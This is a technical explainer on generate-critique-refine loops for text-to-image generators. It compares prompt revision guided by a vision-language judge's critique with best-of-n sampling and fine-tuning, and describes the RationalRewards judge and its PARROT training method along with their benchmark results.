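# Generate-critique-refine loops: revising prompts with a judge's critique instead of sampling more candidates

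## Frozen generators, judges and compute spent at inference

A generate-critique-refine loop is a way to get better output from a generative AI model without retraining it. The model produces an output, most often an image, and a second model, the judge, compares it with the user's request and writes a critique of what is wrong. The critique is used to revise the prompt, and the first model generates a new output. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for its own version, and several other groups have built similar loops. Best-of-n sampling, the simpler alternative, generates n images from the same prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Both methods use extra computing on every request, and people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

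The test set in *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) includes the prompt "a photo of a train above a potted plant". Its prompts combine templates with randomly drawn object names, so some describe unusual scenes. Given this one, an image generator is likely to put the train on the ground behind the plant. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tried in 2023 got only 15% of such position prompts right. *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure with "a horse riding an astronaut", which tends to come out as an astronaut riding a horse. Khan, Jain and colleagues attribute this to the generator falling back on arrangements that were common in its training data.

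To correct the train image, one can generate another image from the same prompt and hope it comes out right. One can also rewrite the prompt, for example as "a train crossing a high bridge, with a potted plant on the ground directly beneath it". With access to the model itself, one can retrain it until it gets positions right.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared drawing more images with retraining the generator, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which anyone can download. For the 79 prompts that specified a position, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the retrained model was correct 92% of the time. Drawing more images also took up to eight times as much compute per prompt at inference. Bhatnagar did not test rewriting the prompt after seeing what had gone wrong.

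### Prompt, seed and weights

A generator computes an image x = G_θ(c, s) from a prompt c, a random seed s and the model's weights θ, which are the billions of numbers set in training. The seed fixes the random noise from which the image starts, so the same prompt, seed and weights give the same image. Varying the seed gives a probability distribution of images for each prompt, p_θ(x | c). Images with the train properly above the plant might make up a third of that distribution, or one part in ten thousand.

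Each of the three responses changes one input. Drawing again changes s and gives another sample from the same distribution. Rewriting the prompt changes c and gives a different distribution, which the same model could already produce. Retraining changes θ.

A frozen generator is one whose parameters θ stay fixed. Sometimes nobody wants to pay for training, and sometimes nobody outside the company can train the model because the company sells images through an online interface and keeps the weights to itself. Khan and colleagues ran their loop on one such model, DALL-E 3, and on several open ones. They used the same seed throughout, so if only the prompt changed between two images, the prompt must account for the difference. When a loop changes the seed as well, it is harder to tell whether an image improved because of the revision or by chance.

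Most text-to-image generators in this literature are diffusion models or close relatives. They start from pure noise and remove it step by step (40 steps in Bhatnagar's runs), with the prompt guiding each step. They learn from captioned images. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* that captions lack the worked reasoning common in language models' training text. They argue that this is why image generators produce a picture in one go and don't learn to correct their own output.

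Instruction-based image editing takes an image and an instruction, such as "move the train onto a bridge", and returns a changed image. The prompt c is then a picture plus a sentence. Editing is both a task in its own right, with its own benchmarks, and a way to repair a generated image without starting over. In the system of Jaiswal and colleagues, an edit usually follows a critique, though the critic can also trigger a fresh start.

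Neither regenerating the image nor editing it is clearly better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, tried both at each turn on a benchmark of prompts that require reasoning. A new image from a revised prompt scored higher in 47% of cases, an edit of the old image scored higher in 39%, and the rest were ties. Because the split is so close, a result for a loop that edits may not hold for one that regenerates.

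The remaining component is the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer "is the train above the plant?" with yes or no, and it can also describe where the train is. Most judges in this field are vision-language models.

### Judges, scores and critiques

A judge is any model that evaluates an output against the request, and it can be simple. In GenEval, an object detector draws a box around the train and another around the plant, and a rule compares the centres of the boxes. Human annotators agreed with this judge 83% of the time and with each other 88% of the time.

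A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences. People compare two images made from the same prompt and pick the better one. The model gives each image x made from prompt c a score r(x, c), and training adjusts the model so that preferred images tend to score higher than rejected ones. The standard method treats σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)) as the probability that a person prefers image A to image B, where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the choices people made.

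People don't have to explain their choices, which keeps the data inexpensive to collect. It also means that a single score combines aesthetics, realism and faithfulness to the prompt, as Ghosh and colleagues noted of the early models of this type. An attractive photograph of a train behind a plant may well outscore an ugly one with the train above the plant, as requested.

Best-of-n sampling needs only one number per image, because it only ranks the candidates. A number is close to useless for rewriting a prompt, since nobody can tell from a score of 2.3 out of 4 that the train needs to go higher. A critique states in words what is wrong with one particular output, for example "the train stands on the ground behind the plant, but the request puts it above". Some judges can only return a number, while others, including RationalRewards, write a critique first and derive the score from it. A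 general-purpose vision-language model can also write critiques with no special training, and Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o this way. Even GenEval's detector produces something similar, because its output for a failed image includes which object is missing or misplaced.

Judges make mistakes fairly often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest judge in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, matched human preferences on 72% to 81% of image pairs, depending on the benchmark. A wrong score can make best-of-n discard a good image, while a wrong critique can lead a refinement loop to change the next prompt in the wrong way.

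Using the same judge to guide the method and grade the final result is also a problem, because any method will score well with the judge it was optimized for. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash inside the loop and stronger models for grading. Bhatnagar likewise kept the model that picked among the samples separate from the automatic judges that graded the outcome, and also had people check the picks.

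### Ways to spend the compute

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. The system uses compute for inference on every request, whereas training is done once.

Best-of-n sampling generates n images from the same prompt with different seeds, has a judge score them, and returns the one with the highest score. This can help a lot when n is large. Bhatnagar cites a case in which best-of-2048 raised the generator SANA 1.5 from 0.81 to 0.96 on GenEval, where the score is roughly the share of images that are correct. Because the draws are independent, they can all run at the same time, but errors in one image have no influence on the next.

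Blind rewriting changes the prompt before any image exists. A language model expands the user's few words into a fuller description, which the generator then uses. For example, the instructions in *PromptEnhancer* (2026), a rewriting system by Linqing Wang, Ximing Xing and colleagues, require the expanded text to keep the subject, colours, sizes and spatial relations of the original. The text may also explain specialist terms, and it should assume a photographic style if the user named none. This method needs no additional generator calls, but the rewriter has to predict what the generator will get wrong. A rewriter that follows these rules could still describe the train and the plant in detail without emphasising "above", the word the generator might get wrong.

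Prompt revision differs from blind rewriting because it changes the prompt after a judge has criticised an image made from it. However, one bad image is weak evidence that the prompt was at fault, since another seed might have come out fine. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier systems in *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*. Their method combines sampling with critique by drawing several samples, looking for failures that recur across them, and revising the prompt to address those failures.

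Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. The generator makes images for a large set of training prompts, a reward model or an automatic rule scores them, and each update makes high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO, the method behind the retrained model in Bhatnagar's study, used GenEval's own detector as the reward and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on that benchmark from 0.63 to 0.95. The training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues report roughly 384 GPU-hours per generator for their own fine-tuning. After training, generating each image can take the same amount of compute as before.

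Best-of-16, by contrast, uses about sixteen times as much compute on every request. Bhatnagar calculates that replacing it on about 134,000 requests saves enough compute to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training. A large service will pass that number quickly, but for someone who has only a few hundred requests or can't change the model's weights, the realistic choice is between sampling and rewriting.

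Comparing those two fairly requires a common unit of compute, usually the generator call. Jaiswal and colleagues define a budget B = T × M, where T is the number of refinement rounds and M is the number of parallel streams. Each call to the generator or the image editor uses one unit, while calls to the judge do not count. Pure sampling gets the same budget B.

Counting only generator calls is clearly fair to sampling when the judge only scores. In Bhatnagar's set-up, generating an image takes 1.75 seconds and the judge's yes-or-no answer takes 0.04. Writing a critique takes longer, about 0.4 seconds per image in the system of Wang and colleagues, which runs a fairly small judge on efficient software. With a large commercial model as the critic and a fast generator, critiques could become a significant share of the total cost, so this report compares methods at equal numbers of generator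 calls and states judge calls separately. Waiting time can still differ, because a loop has to finish one round before it can begin the next, while sixteen independent samples can be generated at the same time if there is enough hardware.

### Two questions about the loop

Suppose each method gets two generator calls. Best-of-2 uses both on the original prompt, while the loop uses one, gets a critique, and uses the other on a revised prompt. The question is whether the critique improves the result more than the extra sample would have.

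If the original prompt succeeds 40% of the time, a second draw after a failure also has a 40% chance of success, without any critique. A second image that beats the first is therefore only weak evidence that the critique helped. Khan and colleagues introduce their method with this kind of comparison, placing an original DALL-E 3 image beside the refined one. The pictures show that the loop can repair an image, but not whether a second try with the old prompt would have done so too.

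If the loop does beat sampling more candidates at equal compute, researchers disagree about why. Wang and colleagues suggest that generators can already make the better image and that poor prompts fail to bring it out. An ability is under-elicited if a frozen generator shows it under some prompt but rarely under the one it received. The latent capability hypothesis is that prompt revision works by drawing out such abilities. Wang and colleagues say this hypothesis still needs to be checked against what happens inside the model.

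Jaiswal and colleagues explain the success of their own loop differently. A prompt with dozens of requirements may be more than a generator can satisfy in one pass, in which case drawing more samples won't help. They argue that repeated edits help because each pass has to deal with only a few requirements and can build on what earlier passes got right.

Both explanations predict that a loop will beat sampling on difficult requests, so a loop that does so at equal compute doesn't show which is right. They differ on whether any single prompt could make the frozen generator succeed reliably in one pass. If the ability was under-elicited, such a prompt exists, whereas Jaiswal and colleagues' explanation implies that none exists for the hardest requests.

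## How the loop turns a critique into a new prompt

Wang and colleagues use a loop in which a single answer from the judge contains both the critique and the new prompt. They published the full instructions that produce this answer, so readers can follow the procedure step by step.

### The RationalRewards loop

For an editing task, the judge receives the user's instruction, the source image and the edited image. It first writes down how it understands the request and what the edit must take into account. It then scores the edit from 1 to 4 on four dimensions and justifies each score.

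Text faithfulness is how accurately the edit follows the instruction, and image faithfulness is how well it preserves what the user did not ask to change. Physical and visual quality covers shadows, perspective, anatomy and defects such as visible seams. Text rendering is whether lettering in the image is correct and legible, and it applies only if the request involves text. Image faithfulness does not apply to text-to-image generation because there is no source image.

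The instructions define each whole-number score and tell the judge to use decimals in between. For text faithfulness, a 4 means every key element appears as described, a 3 means small details are missing or wrong, and a 2 means some key elements are missing or altered. A 1 means the image contradicts the instruction or lacks its main elements.

After the scores, the judge writes a short summary, then adds "refinement comments" on why the original request needs work and which constraints would help. It ends with a refined request, a complete new instruction that can replace the user's. The format includes this request even when the image has no noticeable flaws.

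Wang and colleagues present RationalRewards as a model that reasons before it scores. Its format for comparing two images follows that order, but its format for the loop puts each score before its justification. Language models generate text in order, so a justification can't affect the score it explains, though it can still affect the refined request, which comes last.

If any applicable score is below 3.0, the generator makes a new image from the refined request. Otherwise, the user gets the first image and the refined request goes unused. This rule is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues use when they fine-tune a generator with the same judge. There they average the scores, so three good dimensions can make up for a bad one.

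Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 3.0 partly by calling it the midpoint of the scale, although the midpoint of 1 to 4 is 2.5. Their better reason is that a score of 3 means minor flaws and a 2 means clear ones. They have not systematically tested other thresholds, and note that the best one may depend on the generator and the task's difficulty. A higher threshold would repair more images but also replace more that were already fine.

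The loop revises the prompt at most once. Wang and colleagues write its aim as t* = arg max_t R(G(t)), where t is a prompt, G(t) is the image generated from it and R is the judge's score. The revision attempts one step towards that maximum, but the judge never scores the second image, so the loop doesn't check whether the score rose. Wang and colleagues also describe no accept-or-revert gate, which would keep the new image only if it scored higher than the old one.

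The loop's reported overhead of 0.4 seconds covers only the judge. Each refined case also needs a second generator run, which usually takes much longer. With a generator that takes ten seconds per image, a user would wait 10.4 seconds if the first image passes and 20.4 seconds if it fails. If a fraction f of first images fails, the loop averages 1 + f generator calls per request. At f = 0.3 that is 1.3 calls, compared with two for best-of-2.

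### The general procedure and an example

Other loops differ in the details, but most fit the same outline. Here q is the user's request, c is the current prompt, s is the random seed and x is the image:

```
c ← q
x ← G(c, s)
repeat at most R times:
    scores, critique ← judge(q, x)
    if the scores are good enough: stop
    c ← revise(q, c, critique)
    x_new ← G(c, same or new s)
    optional gate: if x_new does not score above x, stop
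    x ← x_new
return x
```

For editing, G also takes the source image, which stays the same in every round. The RationalRewards loop has R = 1 and no gate, and it combines "judge" and "revise" in one model call.

The judge compares the image with the original request, q, rather than the latest prompt, c. The two are identical in the first round. In later rounds, a judge that used c would treat any detail added by the revision as something the user wanted. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which uses a similar procedure to produce training data, also checks the regenerated image against the original request.

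The following example and its scores are invented. A user uploads a photograph of a café with a green awning and a chalkboard that reads OPEN. The instruction is "make the sign say CLOSED". The generator changes the word correctly but also turns the awning grey.

On image faithfulness, the judge writes: "The awning was green in the source and is now grey, although the user only asked for a change to the sign." The refinement comment is that the instruction should state what to leave alone. The refined request reads: "Replace the word OPEN on the chalkboard with CLOSED, in the same white handwriting. Keep the awning green and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged." The generator then makes a second edit from the source photograph.

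| Dimension | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Text faithfulness | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Image faithfulness | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Physical and visual quality | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Text rendering | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The score of 2.2 triggers the revision. The first column averages 3.2, so a rule based on the average would have accepted the edit with the grey awning. In the second edit the awning is green again, but the lettering is slightly less even than before.

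The published loop would not produce the second column, because it returns the second edit without scoring it. If the new sign had read CLOSD, the user would still have received it. A gate would have returned the first edit instead, which had the right word but the wrong awning, provided the judge detected the missing letter.

### Design choices

In the café example, the critique contains information the prompt lacked. The user had not mentioned the awning, and the judge found the problem by comparing two images. Other failures are harder to turn into a better prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a train above a potted plant" and the train is on the ground, the obvious critique is that the train should be above the plant. The prompt already includes that, so revising it to match the critique would leave it unchanged, and the next image would come from the same distribution as the first.

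When a system trains a generator on critiques of its own images, a revised prompt identical to the original gives the generator nothing to learn. According to *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), this is why earlier systems have the critic expand the prompt. For example, UniEvo-VL requires the new prompt to be complete in itself and "never a terser paraphrase" of the old one. Another system fills in attributes and scene details that the user left open.

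The same reason to expand the prompt applies to a loop that only runs at inference. Putting the train on a high bridge, for example, gives the generator a more familiar scene, but the user never asked for a bridge. The judge has to decide how much it may add, and the RationalRewards instructions leave this fairly open. They call for an "improved, more specific instruction" that addresses the deficiencies.

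The critique and the new prompt can also come from different models. UniEvo-VL has one vision-language model examine the image three times, for its match with the request, for lettering and for visual quality. A second model receives the original prompt and the notes, but not the image, and writes the new prompt. Researchers can therefore replace or test either model separately, but the notes have to contain everything that matters. If a note on the café said only that the awning had the wrong colour, the second model would lack the information to write "green". In RationalRewards, the model that writes the refined request also receives the images.

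#### Free-form critiques and yes/no questions

RationalRewards writes its justifications in free form under four broad headings. *CRAFT* (2025) uses a list of yes/no questions, each about one property that the image should have. For the train, the questions might be "Is there a train?", "Is there a potted plant?" and "Is the train above the plant?" Each "no" comes with an explanation and possible improvements. The model that revises the prompt receives the failed questions with this feedback and tries to get every answer to "yes".

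A judge can probably answer one narrow question from such a checklist more easily than it can assess a whole image, and the checklist gives the loop an obvious stopping point. Because the questions stay the same from round to round, it is also clear whether a revision fixed one thing and broke another. A free-form judge might omit in round two something it mentioned in round one.

But a checklist only covers what its author thought of. Questions derived from "make the sign say CLOSED" would concern the sign, so the checklist would miss the grey awning unless someone had added a question about the rest of the picture. RationalRewards includes an image faithfulness score to catch this kind of error.

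*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* takes the checklist idea further. Its critic receives the image, the prompt and a set of verification questions, and must identify the exact words in the prompt that the image got wrong. For each error, it then writes a sentence with a gap and two ways to fill it, one for the failure and one for the correction. A program checks that the identified words occur exactly once in the prompt and that the two fillings differ. If the critique fails these checks, the system skips that image for the round. The two completed sentences differ only where the image was wrong, which keeps the critic from adding a bridge. The paper uses these sentences to train the generator, and a small contrast is useful for that. A frozen generator that has already ignored "above" may need more than a precisely located correction.

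#### Rounds and memory

When the loop revises a prompt more than once, the model writing the revisions may need a record of earlier attempts. Suppose the first critique of the café image is about a misspelt sign and the second is about the awning. If the model receives only the original request and the second critique, its new prompt could fix the awning but drop the wording that had fixed the sign.

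*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) keeps all previous prompts and critiques available in each round, so information from earlier rounds isn't lost. CRAFT revises the best prompt found so far, so a bad revision doesn't become the starting point for the next one. The two approaches would work together, since they address different problems.

The value of many rounds is less clear. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* uses a loop in which a language model writes a prompt, a fixed generator makes the image, and a Gemini model either passes it or criticises specific parts of the prompt's structure, its match with the request or its aesthetics. Revision helped, but the gains levelled off quickly once the main errors in the prompt were gone. This finding comes from one combination of judge, generator and revision method, but it gives some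 support for stopping after one or two rounds, as RationalRewards does, at least when each round starts a new image.

Continuing a loop is more worthwhile when it can choose between kinds of repair. In Jaiswal and colleagues' system, the critic returns an instruction for the next image and one of four actions: stop, continue from the current best image, go back to an earlier one, or restart. In Liu and colleagues' system, a trained model called the navigator uses the original prompt and the history of images and feedback to choose after each image whether to stop, edit the image or generate a new one.

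#### Stopping and choosing the result

A loop can stop when scores clear a threshold, when every question gets a "yes", when the critic decides to stop, or when the budget runs out. A separate matter is which image to return, because the last one isn't necessarily the best. Liu and colleagues return the image with the highest score from any round:

I_out = I_{t*}, with t* = arg max_t ρ_t,

where ρ_t is the reviewer's score for the image from round t. A revision that makes things worse then costs a generator call but doesn't lower the score of the returned image. The accept-or-revert gate does the same for two images at a time. Adding one to RationalRewards would take one more judge call for each refined image, or about 0.4 seconds at the reported speed.

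Any such rule only keeps the judge's score from falling. If the judge gives the higher score to a glossy picture with the wrong word on the sign, the gate will keep that picture. The gate also makes results harder to interpret. Like best-of-2, a gated loop picks the better of two images, so it could improve on single images even if its revised prompts were no better than the originals.

### What separates the loop from similar methods

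Many methods use a judge to improve images, and their descriptions can sound alike. A generate-critique-refine loop meets four conditions:

1. The generator's weights stay the same from one attempt to the next.
2. The judge examines a finished output.
3. It states in words what is wrong with that output.
4. The critique reaches the generator only through a revised prompt, from which the generator makes a new output.

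The last condition means that x_{t+1} = G_θ(c_{t+1}, s_{t+1}), where c_{t+1} depends on the critique of x_t. The image x_t itself is not an input to the next run.

Blind rewriting fails the second condition because the rewriter has no output to examine, but this is not always a disadvantage. A blind rewriter could not have predicted that the awning would turn grey, but it could add "leave everything else unchanged" to every editing request, which might have been enough in the café example without a second generator call. Wang and colleagues point out that the loop's pairs of original and refined requests could also train another model to improve prompts in advance. The loop would then outperform this blind rewriter only on failures that nobody can foresee from the prompt.

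#### Editing the flawed image

A system that edits the flawed image fails the fourth condition. The next image is x_{t+1} = E(x_t, p_t), where E is an editing model and p_t is an editing instruction. Editing preserves whatever the first attempt got right, which can help when nine of ten objects are already in place, but it also carries over damage. In the café example, an editor that received only the flawed image could turn the awning green again, but it would have to guess the original shade. Starting again from the source avoids this problem.

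The system of Liu and colleagues switches between these methods within a single request. In the first round there is no image yet, so the navigator is a blind rewriter. If it then generates a new image from a revised prompt, that round meets all four conditions, but a round that edits the old image does not. An overall score for the system therefore combines the effects of three methods.

CRAFT's editing version takes an editing instruction that produced a flawed result and rewrites it using the failed questions. This is a generate-critique-refine loop, like the RationalRewards example, if the editor applies the new instruction to the original source image, but step-by-step repair if the editor applies it to the flawed result. The two are easy to confuse because the instruction could be nearly the same in both cases.

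#### Giving the critique to a specially trained generator

Some generators, such as Reflect-DiT, can take an earlier image and a critique of it as additional inputs. An ordinary text-to-image model can't use these inputs without further training, so this approach doesn't work with a closed commercial model. Having the flawed image as input may let the generator make more precise corrections. However, a successful correction wouldn't show that the original generator could have succeeded with a better prompt, because the ability to correct mistakes might have come from the training.

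#### Changing the prompt during denoising

The prompt can change between a diffusion model's denoising steps. In *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Lee and Ye (2025) train a vision-language model to rewrite the prompt while the image is still forming. They presented the method at CVPR 2026 as *PromptLoop*.

A half-denoised image is too noisy to show to an ordinary vision-language model. The generator predicts the noise at each step, however, so one can subtract it and obtain an estimate of the final picture:

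x̂_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂_t) / √ᾱ_t

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε̂_t is the predicted noise, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when less noise remains. The rewriter receives this blurry estimate, the user's request, the current prompt and the step number, and returns a new prompt that guides the generator until the next rewrite. The main configuration uses five rewrites per image. A reward model scores only the finished image, and reinforcement learning makes the rewrites that led to high scores more likely.

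Lee and Ye contrast this with the method of Khan and colleagues, which gives feedback only after the image is complete. PromptLoop needs one run of the generator, while a critique loop needs at least two when the first image fails. But PromptLoop meets neither the second nor the third condition, because its rewriter never examines a finished image and outputs a new prompt without any statement of what was wrong.

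Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 measured how much each part contributed, using the reward model ImageReward, which was also the training target. The generator alone scored 0.08, and adding an untrained rewriter lowered the score to −0.23. Training the rewriter to make one change per image raised it to 0.43, and five changes raised it to 0.49. Including the image estimates raised it to 0.63. Two other measures of image quality hardly changed in that last step, so the evidence that the image estimates help comes mostly from the score that the rewriter was trained to increase.

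Lee and Ye also found that the trained rewriter does not need the image estimates at inference and can write all the prompts before generation begins. In that mode, PromptLoop is a blind rewriter that supplies a series of prompts instead of one. It learned from images during training, but it doesn't adjust its prompts to the image being generated.

*TTGen*, by Qiao, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to a real critique. At each denoising step, a vision-language model compares the estimated picture with the request, describes what is missing and writes several revised prompts. The generator tries them, and the system continues with the result that has the highest CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. For "a desk with computers and monitors and books", the model detected at step 10 of 50 that the books were missing and added "a neatly organized stack of books".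 By step 40, it judged the picture satisfactory and left the prompt unchanged.

This fails only the second condition, because the critique concerns a forecast of the image. A forecast is a weaker basis for criticism, since an object missing at step 10 might have appeared by step 50. But early corrections can still change the composition. Qiao and colleagues found that revising the prompt only during the first five steps gave clearly worse results, while revising it during the first 20 or 30 worked nearly as well as revising it throughout. Their method averaged a CLIP score of 27.1, compared with 25.3 for ordinary generation. That is not strong evidence for the critiques, because the system used the same score to select candidates and ordinary generation got only one attempt.

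*PreviewDiff* (2026) describes another method that works on unfinished output. A judge scores previews of images or videos and proposes short corrections, which the system appends to the user's prompt under the heading "FIX NOTES". With some generators, the system can also put the errors in a negative prompt, a second text that describes what to avoid. This is a cautious form of prompt revision because it leaves the user's own words intact. It would be a generate-critique-refine loop if the judge scored finished images and the system restarted generation after each critique.

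#### Borderline cases

UniEvo-VL runs the full loop to select revised prompts from which the generator can learn. It generates an image, criticises it, revises the prompt, generates a second image and checks it. If the second image passes, the system uses the revised prompt as a training signal, but does not use the image itself as a training target. The four conditions hold during data collection, but the method as a whole changes the weights, and a user of the trained model would get an answer in one pass.

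A person can also perform part of the loop. In the online demo of TIGER-Lab's RationalRewards, users can upload an image and its prompt to receive scores and a refined prompt. They complete the loop by hand if they run the refined prompt in the same generator, but only reading the scores uses RationalRewards just as a judge. The process doesn't have to be automatic to count as a loop, though a user who rewrites the refined prompt adds a second critic.

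Commercial products are harder to classify. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that the product can "double-check its output". This would be a generate-critique-refine loop only if the system also used what it found to write a new prompt and generate another image. The safety check in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card is easier to classify. A model examines the finished image for policy violations before the user sees it, and this step can block the image but doesn't revise the prompt to produce a better one.

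## How a reward model is trained to write useful critiques

The judge in the RationalRewards loop scores an image, explains what is wrong with it and writes the next prompt in one answer. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and most training data cover only one of them.

A judge can rank two edits correctly and still describe them falsely. Suppose one edit of the café photograph leaves the awning green and another turns it grey. The judge correctly ranks the green awning higher, but its critique wrongly describes the lettering in the other edit as blurred. The next prompt will then include a request for sharper letters, and the awning may well turn grey again. A true description doesn't guarantee good advice either. For the train image, the obvious critique only repeats the prompt.

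A critique's advice can also work when its description of the problem is partly false. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program must count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each kind separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. For the string 10 and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critic correctly judges the program wrong and mentions the overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends checking every substring one by one. That would give the right answer, though slowly, and the programmer wouldn't need to understand the original bug.

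### Reasons as a hidden variable

Preference data don't include people's reasons for their choices, and paying people to explain tens of thousands of them would be expensive. Wang and colleagues instead have a large model reconstruct the reasons. Their method, PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), treats the reason as a latent variable, something that influenced the data but that nobody recorded.

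Let x be a request with two images, y the person's choice, and z a rationale in words. The judge writes a rationale first and then names the better image, so the probability that it makes the person's choice is a sum over every rationale it might write:

P_θ(y | x) = Σ_z P_θ(z | x) · P_θ(y | x, z)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible texts. The standard way around the problem is to bring in a second distribution, q(z | x, y), which proposes rationales when the choice is already known. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum, and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives the evidence lower bound:

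log P_θ(y | x) ≥ E_{z∼q}[log P_θ(y | x, z)] − D_KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P_θ(z | x))

The prediction term, on the left of the minus sign, is high when the rationales make the person's choice easy to predict. The term on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the rationales q writes when given the person's choice with those the judge would write without it. Subtracting it penalises rationales that the judge would be unlikely to write without seeing the choice.

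PARROT turns the bound into three phases. In the first, a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, receives the request, both images and a hint that states which image the person preferred. It compares the images on each dimension, writing a justification, a score for each image and a winner. Without the hint, the teacher agrees with people on only 64% to 76% of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

The second phase is a filter for the prediction term. The teacher reads each rationale again without the hint and picks the preferred image. PARROT keeps the rationale only if the answer matches the person's choice. About 72% pass, leaving about 57,600 of the 80,000 pairs. Among the rejects, Wang and colleagues found rationales that described things absent from the image, supported the wrong image despite the hint, or were too vague to favour either image.

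In the third phase, an 8-billion-parameter student model learns to write the surviving rationales from the request and images alone. Since q is now fixed, minimizing the divergence term is the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's text word by word.

### From pairs to single images

During the loop, the judge must assess a single image without a comparison. According to Wang and colleagues, a model trained only on pairs often fails at this. They therefore have the teacher assess each image separately, with the filtered comparison as a reference. They instruct the teacher to take what is useful from the comparison, never mention it, and write as if the judgment were its own. This produces about 98,000 single-image assessments, which the student trains on together with the comparisons.

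Wang and colleagues acknowledge two ways this step can fail. One is calibration drift, where the teacher ranks two images correctly but gives them the wrong absolute scores. If both café edits scored above 3, the loop would send the grey awning to the user without any revision. The other is context dependence, where an image's score still depends on the image it was compared with. A mediocre edit might get 3.4 if the other image was terrible and 2.6 if it was excellent.

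The written definitions of each score are meant to limit calibration drift. The only safeguard against context dependence is the instruction to judge independently, which seems weak when the same prompt supplies the comparison.

The student is trained to score and explain, but the loop also needs it to rewrite prompts. The published templates for both kinds of training data end with a summary of the evaluation, and the refinement comments and refined request appear only in the prompt for the loop itself. The student's ability to rewrite prompts presumably comes from the general-purpose Qwen model it started as.

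### How well the trained judge predicts preferences

Wang and colleagues tested the student on three collections of image pairs with known human preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people. MMRB2 is short for Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Judge | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
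| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Same model, direct distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 74.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

RationalRewards improved on its untrained starting point by 5 to 30 points. It also beat its teacher, which is four times as large, on every benchmark. It can do this because the human choices contain information the teacher lacks. Some of the leads are tiny, though. EditReward-Bench has only 133 pairs, so a difference of two points there is about three pairs.

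The most informative comparison is with direct distillation, which trains the same 8B model on the same amount of the teacher's output but doesn't use the known preferences as PARROT does. RationalRewards scored 5 to 17 points higher, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the rationalisation process, not simply from a larger teacher.

The result shows that the teacher alone does not explain the advantage. But PARROT brings human choices into the training data through both the hint and the filter, so the advantage could come more from those choices than from the rationales. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the same choices without rationales, and the table includes no such model.

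The closest comparison is EditReward, a reward model that gives only scores and was trained on 200,000 pairs of edits. A version of RationalRewards built on an older 7B model beat it by 1 to 10 points on all three editing tests, with only 30,000 editing pairs in its training data. This is some evidence that written reasons help a model learn more from each human choice, although RationalRewards also learned from a 32B teacher and EditReward did not.

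### A rationale can predict a choice without being true

None of these numbers measure whether the critiques are true, and PARROT's filter doesn't check that either. In the filter's mathematical definition, the teacher receives x, which includes the images, but the printed prompt for this step contains only the request and the rationale.

Suppose a person preferred edit A, and the teacher writes that edit B's lettering is distorted when it is perfect. The rationale clearly points to A, so it passes. An invented flaw leads to rejection only if it points to the wrong image. The rationale also includes both images' scores and a winner on each dimension, so the teacher can often find the answer without considering the arguments.

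The evidence lower bound has the same weakness. If the entire rationale is "A is better" whenever the person chose A, it predicts the choice perfectly, and the prediction term reaches its maximum of zero. The divergence term then equals −log P_θ(y | x), the loss from predicting the choice directly from the images, and the bound becomes exact. A rationale that explains nothing can therefore do as well on this objective as a detailed one. The objective doesn't require the detail in PARROT's rationales, which comes from the instructions to the teacher.

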